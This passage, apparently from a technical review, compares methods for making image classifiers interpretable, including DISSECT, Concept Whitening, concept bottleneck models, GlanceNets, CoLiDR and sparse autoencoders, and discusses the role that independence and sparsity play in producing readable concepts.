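| iCaps | 99.2 | 92.0 | 98.4 |

On house numbers, iCaps makes 8 errors per 100 images, compared with 5.5 for ResNet-18 and 2.9 for DeepCaps.

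For celebrity images, the user sees values for eight concepts, including hair length, make-up, beard, clothes and smiling. Jung and colleagues named the concepts by looking at images with high and low values for each. They tested the explanations on four example photographs, without outside participants. One woman was classified correctly with a confidence of 0.999, which they attribute to her long hair, pale skin, smile, and lack of a beard or a man's fringe.

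The confidence is the length of the vector, so each concept's share is its squared value divided by the squared length. Smiling, at −0.523, contributed most to "woman", with a share of 27%. Skin tone contributed 22%, and hair length, the first reason in the written explanation, only 7%. Jung and colleagues trace the smiling concept to an imbalance in the photographs, where women smile about twice as often as men, and suggest using the model to detect such biases.

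The vector's length also doesn't depend on the signs of its values, so a value of +0.523 for smiling would have added just as much to the confidence, although it would have described the opposite expression. Reading these values like the weighted contributions of a linear head would therefore be a mistake.

### Explaining an existing classifier

*DISSECT* leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a generator to explain it, so the classifier loses no accuracy. The generator receives an image, a concept's index and a target probability, and must change the image so that the classifier outputs that probability. The user sees several rows of images, each showing a different way to move the classifier's output from one label to the other.

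Without a further constraint, all the rows could show the same change. Another network is therefore trained to predict which concept changed, given the images before and after, and the generator is trained to make this prediction easy. iCaps uses a similar network to keep its concepts from overlapping. In both systems, this network favors changes that look different from one another, whether or not the concept values are statistically independent.

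In one experiment, the classifier accepted an image from 3D Shapes if the object was red or the floor was cyan. The paper compares DISSECT with several VAEs modified to make some of their latent dimensions influence the classifier, and with a generator that has two concept settings but no network to keep them distinct.

| Method | Correlation between concept setting and classifier output | Generated images with the intended label (%) | Concept identified correctly (%) |
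|---|---|---|---|
| Modified β-VAE | 0.0 | 50.0 | 90.7 |
| Modified DIP-VAE | 0.1 | 52.3 | 97.2 |
| Modified β-TCVAE | 0.5 | 50.0 | 100 |
| Generator without separation | 0.9 | 99.7 | 45.3 |
| DISSECT | 0.8 | 98.7 | 100 |

The β-TCVAE's latent dimensions produced perfectly distinguishable changes, but the classifier gave the generated images the intended label only half the time, no better than chance. So latent dimensions can be independent and visually distinct without explaining a particular decision.

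The comparison may be harsh on the VAEs. A test network could distinguish nearly all their images from real ones, and a classifier may respond unpredictably to blurry input. The task also suits them badly, because a dimension that perfectly tracked floor colour could pass through cyan in the middle of its range. The classifier's output would then rise and fall along that dimension, giving a low correlation.

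DISSECT's developers deliberately biased a smile detector by training it on celebrity photographs in which every smiling person had blond hair or a fringe and nobody else had either. DISSECT turned the hair blond in one row of images and added a fringe in the other, whereas the generator without separation made the same change in both. The developers had set the number of concepts to two, matching the number of planted biases, but someone investigating an unfamiliar classifier would not know how many to ask for.

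A network judged whether the changes were distinct, and the developers named the concepts themselves, so none of these results comes from studies with participants. The developers write that such studies are still needed to show whether the concepts are meaningful and whether ranking them by importance helps users.

### Skin lesions and plant disease

The third experiment in *DISSECT* imitates a medical problem. Dermatologists look for asymmetry, jagged borders, uneven colour and large size when they assess a possible melanoma. They also tend to mark suspicious lesions with a pen, and earlier work found that a real classifier relied on these markings. The experiment uses more than 2,600 small, generated images of artificial lesions with all these properties, with surgical markings drawn more often on the malignant ones.

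DISSECT found five concepts, named colour, diameter, asymmetry, border, and surgical markings with colour. The classifier gave DISSECT's generated images the intended label 97.8% of the time, compared with 95.3% for images from the generator without separation. A test network recognised the concept that had changed far more often in DISSECT's images, with a recall of 74.6% compared with 0.7% for the other generator.

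These numbers are encouraging for finding a shortcut planted in synthetic data, but they don't show that a doctor would spot one in a hospital's classifier, and the paper reports no test with clinicians. The closest support it cites is a study by Cai and colleagues, in which pathologists worked through cases faster with a tool that let them gradually change a concept than with example images alone. That study shows medical experts can use gradual changes, but it didn't test DISSECT.

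The closest case for real photographs is the plant disease classifier in *Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders* (Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka, 2021). It combines a split latent representation with the total correlation penalty of the β-TCVAE. An extra network is trained to predict the disease from the part of the representation that should not contain it, while the encoder is trained to make that prediction fail. A three-layer classification head is then trained to predict the disease from the means of the remaining latents.

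This head is too complex to read directly, so the program approximates it near the decision in question:

1. It finds pairs of points on either side of the boundary between, for example, "black rot" and "healthy".
2. It fits a linear classifier to the head's outputs at 1,000 such points.
3. It multiplies each latent dimension's weight by the difference between the two sides, which gives the importance of that dimension.
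4. It decodes a traversal along the most important dimensions, from the diseased leaf towards a healthy one.

The user sees a leaf whose brown patches shrink or whose yellow areas turn green. This is more specific than a heat map, which marks the place on the leaf but does not show whether colour or wrinkling mattered there. However, the importance values describe a linear approximation of the classifier's head, so they are accurate only to the extent that the approximation matches it.

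With 320 latent dimensions, the method compared as follows with VGG-11, an ordinary image classifier that Habaragamuwa and colleagues had not specially tuned:

| Leaves | Classes | VGG-11 (%) | Explainable classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape | 4 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Apple | 4 | 96.7 | 88.3 |
| Potato | 3 | 98.9 | 88.9 |
| Grape | 2 | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Apple | 2 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| Potato | 2 | 100.0 | 98.3 |

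Each class had only 30 test images, so the difference for four classes of grape leaves is 3 images out of 120, which could easily be chance. The shortfalls of 10 out of 120 apple images and 9 out of 90 potato images are less likely to be chance. A variant that gives each of two classes its own latent dimensions matched VGG-11 on grapes and potatoes and beat it on apples, with 98.3% accuracy.

Habaragamuwa and colleagues judged the explanations by eye. They acknowledge that some changes were hard to see and that a traversal could add signs of another disease to a healthy leaf. With 20 latent dimensions, the explanations were simpler, often just a change from yellow to green, but the classifier was less accurate on apples and grapes. They report no tests of the explanations with growers or plant pathologists.

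### What the separating terms contributed

Researchers would have to retrain and retest the same system without the independence penalty to show that the penalty improved its explanations, and none of these studies did so. DiSENN, for example, changed both the model and the display, replacing example images with traversals. The traversals alone might have made SENN's concepts easier to follow, and a plain autoencoder can also produce them because it has a decoder. In Ross and colleagues' slider experiment, people did about equally well with a plain autoencoder and a VAE on handwritten digits, so it is risky to assume that the VAE was responsible for any improvement.

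The leaf study comes closest, because Habaragamuwa and colleagues varied the weight on total correlation between 125 and 1,000. Raising it lowered total correlation, but also worsened reconstruction and reduced accuracy on apple and grape leaves. The images lost fine detail, including the small spots that identify some of the diseases, much as the bruise vanished first in the three-factor example. Accuracy on potato leaves, whose lesions are large, hardly fell. The researchers saw a relatively good separation of features at the highest weight, but they didn't measure it or include a version with weight zero for comparison.

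The studies that did remove a separating term removed the network that identifies the changed concept. When Jung and colleagues took it out of iCaps, different dimensions produced nearly identical changes to handwritten digits. *DISSECT* varied its weight on the celebrity photographs:

| Weight | Concept identified correctly (%) | Generated images with the intended label (%) | Generated images told from real ones (%) |
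|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.7 | 99.5 | 49.3 |
| 0.1 | 82.3 | 99.4 | 49.6 |
| 1 | 96.0 | 98.6 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 95.0 | 99.2 | 49.2 |
| 10 | 96.0 | 52.1 | 98.3 |
| 100 | 96.3 | 59.8 | 99.7 |

A weight between 1 and 2 made the concepts distinct with almost no downside, while a weight of 10 ruined the images. The first result partly follows from the training, since the measure uses a new network for the same task that the separating term trains for. Still, the experiment links an improvement to one component, which the work on β-VAE versions of SENN never did.

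That component does not penalise dependence, and iCaps probably encourages it. iCaps has no KL term on its concept values, and one of its losses requires every concept to differ between the classes. Hair length, make-up and beard are all associated with a person's sex, so these values are almost certainly correlated. A penalty on total correlation would push the encoder to merge them, as it would merge an apple's redness and softness.

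Distinct changes don't guarantee nameable concepts either. Suppose one setting makes an apple redder and softer, and another makes it redder and firmer. A network could easily tell the two apart, even though each mixes colour and firmness. DISSECT's fifth concept for skin lesions may be an example, because it changed the surgical markings and the colour together.

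## Concept labels, whitening and sparsity compared with independence

Ordinary image classifiers contain units that match nameable concepts, although nobody trains the units to be independent. A unit is one output channel of a layer and can be interpreted like a latent dimension. Researchers have rotated such units, whitened them, tied them to concept labels and made them sparse, and the results help show how much independence matters for interpretability.

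### Readable units in ordinary classifiers

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted how many concepts the units of a trained network match. They assembled images with labels for more than a thousand concepts, such as objects, materials and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they found the image regions where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. They then divided the overlap between these regions and a concept's labelled regions by the total area they cover. A unit counts as a detector for that concept if this score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size pass if they share about 8% of their area.

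Among the units in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels, compared with 91% of labels written by humans. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels.

Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier they had trained to recognise scenes. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, although the rotated network can still make the same predictions. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The match between units and concepts therefore depends on the axes that training found, and accuracy alone can't explain why training found those axes. It plausibly did so because the network applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, which makes some axes more useful than others during training.

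Three repeat runs with different starting weights had similar numbers of detectors, whereas disentanglement scores for VAEs vary a lot with the seed. The training task made more difference than the starting weights. Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained to recognise objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that help to identify it. Tripling the width of the last convolutional layer in a version of AlexNet without fully connected layers also produced many more detectors, with accuracy about half a point lower.

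Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit to mean 0 and variance 1 over a minibatch, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but, according to Bau and colleagues, "seems to decrease interpretability significantly". They suspect that it "whitens" the activations, which lets the network rotate its axes more easily during training. They didn't test this explanation, and batch normalisation doesn't remove correlations between units, as whitening would. ResNet normally uses batch normalisation, yet it had more detectors than any other architecture they compared, though it was also much deeper than AlexNet.

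### Whitening and the choice of rotation

Whitening gives every dimension variance 1 and removes all correlation between dimensions. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the latents, a whitening matrix *W* satisfies

$$W^{\mathsf T}W = \Sigma^{-1}$$

Multiplying *W* by any rotation gives another valid whitening matrix, so the decorrelated axes can still point in any direction.

Whitening can mix the factors even when it changes the original values as little as possible. For apples whose colour *c* and size *s* have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, this whitening replaces colour with 1.49*c* − 0.75*s*. The new dimension has a correlation of 0.89 with colour but also 0.45 with size. A large apple of average colour will therefore seem less red than average on this dimension.

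*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) uses labelled examples to choose the rotation. Its module replaces one batch normalisation layer in a classifier. Most training steps reduce the classification error with the rotation fixed. Every 20 minibatches, the program feeds in examples of each concept and adjusts only the rotation, so that images of beds, for example, have high values on the "bed" axis. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main training images don't need concept labels.

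Chen, Bei and Rudin added the module to networks already trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and trained them for one more pass through the data. They tested three randomly chosen concepts in each of five runs.

| Network | Original accuracy (%) | With Concept Whitening (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 53.6 | 53.3 |
| ResNet18 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| ResNet50 | 54.7 | 54.9 |
| DenseNet161 | 55.3 | 55.5 |

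The largest loss was 0.6 points, far smaller than the β-VAE classifier's loss on CIFAR10, although the two experiments used different networks and data.

The measure of concept purity was how often a random image of a concept had a higher value on that concept's axis than a random image without the concept. In the 16th layer of ResNet18, purity was 99% for airplanes, 97% for people and 91% for beds. In the second layer, it was 82%, 76% and 69%. The images with the highest "airplane" values in that layer mostly showed pale objects on blue backgrounds. Across 14 concepts, the axes were generally purer than both the best single unit of an ordinary network and directions fitted to the concepts after training.

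These results combine whitening with concept labels. Isolating the effect of each would require testing all four combinations of whitening and labels, but Chen, Bei and Rudin report only three. The table gives the average similarity between images of different concepts, relative to that between images of the same concept. Lower values mean the concepts are better separated.

| | No concept labels | Concept labels |
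|---|---|---|
| Batch normalisation | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Whitening | not tested | 0.35 |

Without whitening, training the network to recognise the concepts barely separated them. The labels probably contributed little to the drop to 0.35, because the concept examples train only the rotation, and rotating a set of vectors doesn't change the angles between them. Whitening alone might therefore have separated the concepts about as well, but their directions would not have lined up with the axes. Measuring concept purity after whitening with a random rotation would show how much the labels contribute to naming individual dimensions.

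The module's named concepts also explain only part of the network's decision. In a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or not, Chen, Bei and Rudin assigned two of 512 axes to the concepts "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm". They measured an axis's importance by shuffling its values across images and recording how much the error rose. The age axis had almost no importance, and the size axis mattered more than most. The most important axis had no assigned concept, so an explanation that listed only the two named concepts would have omitted it. The images that activated this axis most suggested that it responded to lesion borders, which doctors consider important, but confirming this would require a doctor to label borders.

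They acknowledge that complete decorrelation may be too strict for concepts that occur together, such as "airplane" and "sky". They propose giving each general topic a group of dimensions that can be correlated with one another but not with those of other topics.

### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

A concept bottleneck model uses labels more directly, by passing only its predicted concepts to the classification head. It does not require the concepts to be independent, and it generally did better than a VAE in Kazhdan and colleagues' comparison. But concept leakage can occur even when every predicted concept matches its label.

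Suppose a model sorts red apples into "sell" and "reject" using only the concept "red". Half of the apples are bruised and should be rejected. The encoder could output 0.95 for sound apples and 0.85 for bruised ones. Both values round to "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect. A head that computes 20 × "red" − 18 gives sound apples a score of +1 and bruised apples −1, so it sorts them all correctly. A user who reads the explanation would conclude that the rejected apples weren't red enough.

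Training would encourage this. Compared with outputting 0.95 for every apple, encoding the bruise raises the average concept loss by about 0.06 nats and lowers the label loss by 0.38 nats. Passing only "yes" or "no" to the head would prevent this particular encoding, but the head would then have no way to detect bruises.

Leakage can also occur when the encoder never trains on the final task. In *GlanceNets*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) repeated an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which the encoder learns two concepts, "4" and "5", from images of those digits alone. A linear head then uses the two concept values to classify other digits as even or odd. If the concepts meant only "4" and "5", the head should do no better than guessing, but it was right about 64% of the time. The concept values evidently also depended on shapes that other digits share.

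### Aligning latents with the generating factors

GlanceNets are classifiers designed to prevent both vague concepts and leakage. Marconato and colleagues define interpretability as alignment between the latent dimensions and the factors that generated the data, or at least those that people understand. As in the knob game, the dimensions must be disentangled, and each must rise or fall steadily with its factor. The factors may be correlated, and one factor may have several latent dimensions if each meets both conditions.

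They accept that some mixtures remain readable, because a rotated coordinate system is still a coordinate system. That may be optimistic for ordinary users, since sliders that moved a figure diagonally confused one of Ross and colleagues' participants.

A GlanceNet is a β-VAE with a linear head. The head receives only the latent dimensions assigned to concepts, *z*<sub>J</sub>, and any others serve reconstruction alone. For each labelled image, training maximises

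$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z) + \log p(y|z_J)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big)$$

and a further term rewards latent values that match the available concept labels. The prior *p*(*z*|*y*) is a separate normal distribution for each class. If each of these treats the latent dimensions as independent, the penalty acts within classes and so doesn't favour merging redness with softness.

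After training, the model refuses to classify an input if its latent values are far from the centre of every class, or if the decoder reconstructs it badly. Marconato and colleagues set both limits so that about 95% of the training images pass.

GlanceNets were better aligned than concept bottleneck models in 13 of 15 comparisons and about as accurate in 14. The comparisons used dSprites, the MPI3D robot arm scenes and celebrity photographs, with concept labels for between 1% and 100% of the training images. Alignment was measured with a linear version of the DCI score. The advantage in alignment reached 15% on dSprites and was at least 8% on MPI3D. On the photographs it was almost 8% with full labelling, although these tests covered only ten attributes that the bottleneck models could learn well.

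On the two synthetic datasets, both kinds of model were already well aligned when trained with 1% of the labels, so labels seem to account for much of the alignment. The bottleneck models had no KL term, decoder or class-specific prior. Any of these could have caused the other models' extra alignment, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of independence.

The leakage tests do remove one component, the rejection of unfamiliar inputs. In the second test, the models trained on dSprites figures that stayed near one position, and a linear head then had to use the learned concepts to classify figures by position. The leakage score runs from 0% for guessing to 100% for perfect classification:

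| Model | Even and odd digits | Position in dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | about 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | about 2% | negligible |

Without rejection, the disentangled models leaked at least as much as the concept bottleneck models. Marconato and colleagues conclude that disentanglement and alignment are not enough to prevent leakage. Rejecting an image means making no prediction for it, and the full model rejected about 85% of the digit images. Rejection would not help with the bruised apples, because bruises occur throughout the training images and the model would not reject them as unfamiliar.

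### Building a concept from several latents

In *CoLiDR*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object to giving each concept its own latent dimension. People label photographs with concepts such as "black hair" and "straight hair", but "black hair" combines a colour with a part of the body, and a beard can also be black. Sinha et al. argue that forcing individual latents to match such labels could undermine disentanglement, since the latents are supposed to capture simpler factors.

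CoLiDR therefore trains a β-VAE with 64 or 512 latent dimensions and builds concepts from them. A small network transforms each latent separately, and each concept is a weighted sum of the results:

$$c_i = b_i + \sum_j w_{ij}\,a_j(z_j)$$

Concept labels supervise these sums, and a linear head predicts the class from them. A further penalty keeps most of the transformed values near zero, so only a few latents should contribute much to a concept. Another part of the network reconstructs the latents from the concepts.

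Sinha and colleagues also ran the system with an ordinary VAE, which shows what a higher β adds when concept labels are available. The concept errors below are misclassification rates for the two photograph datasets and root mean squared errors for the synthetic ones.

| Dataset | Accuracy, concept bottleneck | Accuracy, β = 1 | Accuracy, higher β | Concept error, β = 1 | Concept error, higher β |
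|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.924 | 0.931 | 0.929 | 0.070 | 0.069 |
| 3D Shapes | 0.913 | 0.911 | 0.916 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Celebrities | 0.828 | 0.821 | 0.828 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| Animals | 0.531 | 0.515 | 0.521 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

Raising β changed accuracy by less than a percentage point on every dataset. The concept error fell noticeably only on the animal photographs, where the concept bottleneck model's error was even lower, at 0.33. Sinha and colleagues suggest that VAEs did not disentangle these photographs well because there were fewer of them and they had cluttered backgrounds. They write that CoLiDR outperforms the bottleneck model on three of the four datasets, but on the celebrity photographs the two have the same accuracy.

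CoLiDR was much better than the concept bottleneck model at showing where a concept appears in a photograph. Heat maps for the two latents that contributed most to a concept had an average overlap score of 0.63 with the correct region, compared with 0.24 for the bottleneck model. Heat maps are useful for locating hair or glasses, but they don't show whether a latent represents the hair's colour or its shape. Sinha and colleagues don't report the overlap score for β = 1, so the improvement may come from building concepts out of several latents rather than from the stronger penalty.

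### Sparsity instead of independence

Sparse autoencoders take a different route to readable units. They compress nothing, and instead expand the activations of an existing network into a larger set of features, only a few of which should be active for any input. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for separating properties inside language models, used one to turn 4,096 activations from the model Llama 2 into 16,384 features. For an activation vector *n*, its autoencoder computes features *f* and minimises the reconstruction error plus the sum of the features' absolute values:

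$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_1(n-b_2)+b_1\big), \qquad \mathcal L = \|n-(W_2f+b_2)\|_2 + \|f\|_1$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Other versions keep only the *k* largest values. This loss does not require the features to be independent, so features for "dog" and "leash" can often be active together.

Unlike decorrelation, sparsity can favour particular axes. Suppose the sparsity penalty is the sum of absolute values, and an apple is unusual only in colour, so its values for colour and size are (1, 0). The penalty is 1, but a rotation of 45° raises it to 1.41. If most apples are unusual in only one respect, the penalty therefore favours separate dimensions, as in Lachapelle and colleagues' argument for sparse heads. But if the two properties usually occur together, as in (1, 1), the same rotation lowers the penalty from 2 to 1.41, so sparsity favours a merged feature, just as an independence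 penalty does for redness and softness.

Sparsity and independence can also go together. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) describes variational sparse coding, a VAE whose prior treats each latent dimension independently, setting it to zero with a fixed probability and otherwise drawing it from a normal distribution.

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) comes closest to comparing sparsity and independence without concept labels. It compares sparse features with the uncorrelated directions found by PCA, the approximately independent ones found by independent component analysis, the model's original units and random directions. The score measures how well a language model can describe a feature and then predict its activations from that description. Sparse features scored higher overall,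 but their advantage shrank in later layers. They were comparable to independent components in the fourth layer and scored only slightly higher than the alternatives in the last.

This suggests that sparsity often produces more readable features than independence does, but not at every layer. The independent components were at a disadvantage because the method was slow and ran on only about 4 million activations. The score is also automatic, and the features came from a language model rather than a classifier with a few latent dimensions.

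*Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether adding a VAE's KL term improves a sparse autoencoder that keeps the *k* largest activations. With fixed noise variance, training can change only the μ²/2 part of the KL term for each dimension, so the term just penalises large activations. Rotating the activations doesn't change their sum of squares, so the term doesn't favour readable axes. Sampling the noise ruined reconstruction because it changed which features were among the *k* largest. The paper concludes that the combination "fails to improve on existing methods".

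Sparse autoencoders have also drawn criticism. *RAVEL* notes that the original activations can be recovered exactly only if the reconstruction error is zero, and that the features have no obvious meanings until someone interprets them. Reconstruction error matters for a classifier because the head may use information that the sparse features leave out. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* adds that the expansion alters the geometry of the original representation and that the learned features are not unique. If two training runs divide the same activations differently, a reader can't treat either set of features as the model's own concepts. A 2025 paper by Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, cited in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), makes a similar claim in its title, "Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis".

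### A sparse rotation

*Conceptualizing Embeddings* proposes CEDAR, a method that learns only a rotation of a vision-language model's embeddings and keeps the original number of dimensions. Such models represent images and text as vectors. CEDAR rotates an image's embedding, keeps the few coordinates with the largest absolute values, rotates back and compares the result with the original. Training adjusts the rotation to reduce the difference, with a target of ten coordinates per image. CEDAR then names each axis after the word whose text embedding points in the most similar direction, so the names come from a model already trained to match images with text. The method is meant to find approximately independent factors, but its loss has no term for independence.

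The method came with three small user studies:

| Participants | Images | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 8 | Choose between five-word explanations from CEDAR and a sparse autoencoder | Participants preferred CEDAR's |
| 22 | 8 | Select the relevant words from three by each method | They selected more of CEDAR's |
| 21 | 10 | Rate captions generated from full, CEDAR and unrotated sparse embeddings | CEDAR's came close to the full embedding's, and the unrotated version's mostly got low ratings |

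The first two studies used a Matryoshka autoencoder, which was not the strongest competitor in the paper's automatic tests. The researchers compared the methods at three matched levels of reconstruction error. At the lowest level, CEDAR needed 11.5 active coordinates per image, the Matryoshka autoencoder 8.1, and an autoencoder called BatchTopK only 4.2. BatchTopK also preserved more of the information needed to classify the images. Participants might not have preferred CEDAR's words if the studies had compared them with BatchTopK's.

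The third study isolates the effect of the rotation more cleanly, because its sparse model without disentanglement only dropped coordinates from the original embedding. The learned rotation preserved much more of an image's content when only a few coordinates remained. But participants rated whole captions, so the study doesn't show that they understood individual coordinates. Comparing CEDAR with PCA would help explain the improvement, because PCA also rotates the embedding and makes the coordinates uncorrelated. If PCA's captions were as good as CEDAR's, decorrelation might explain the improvement, but if they were much worse, the improvement would have to come from choosing the rotation for sparsity.
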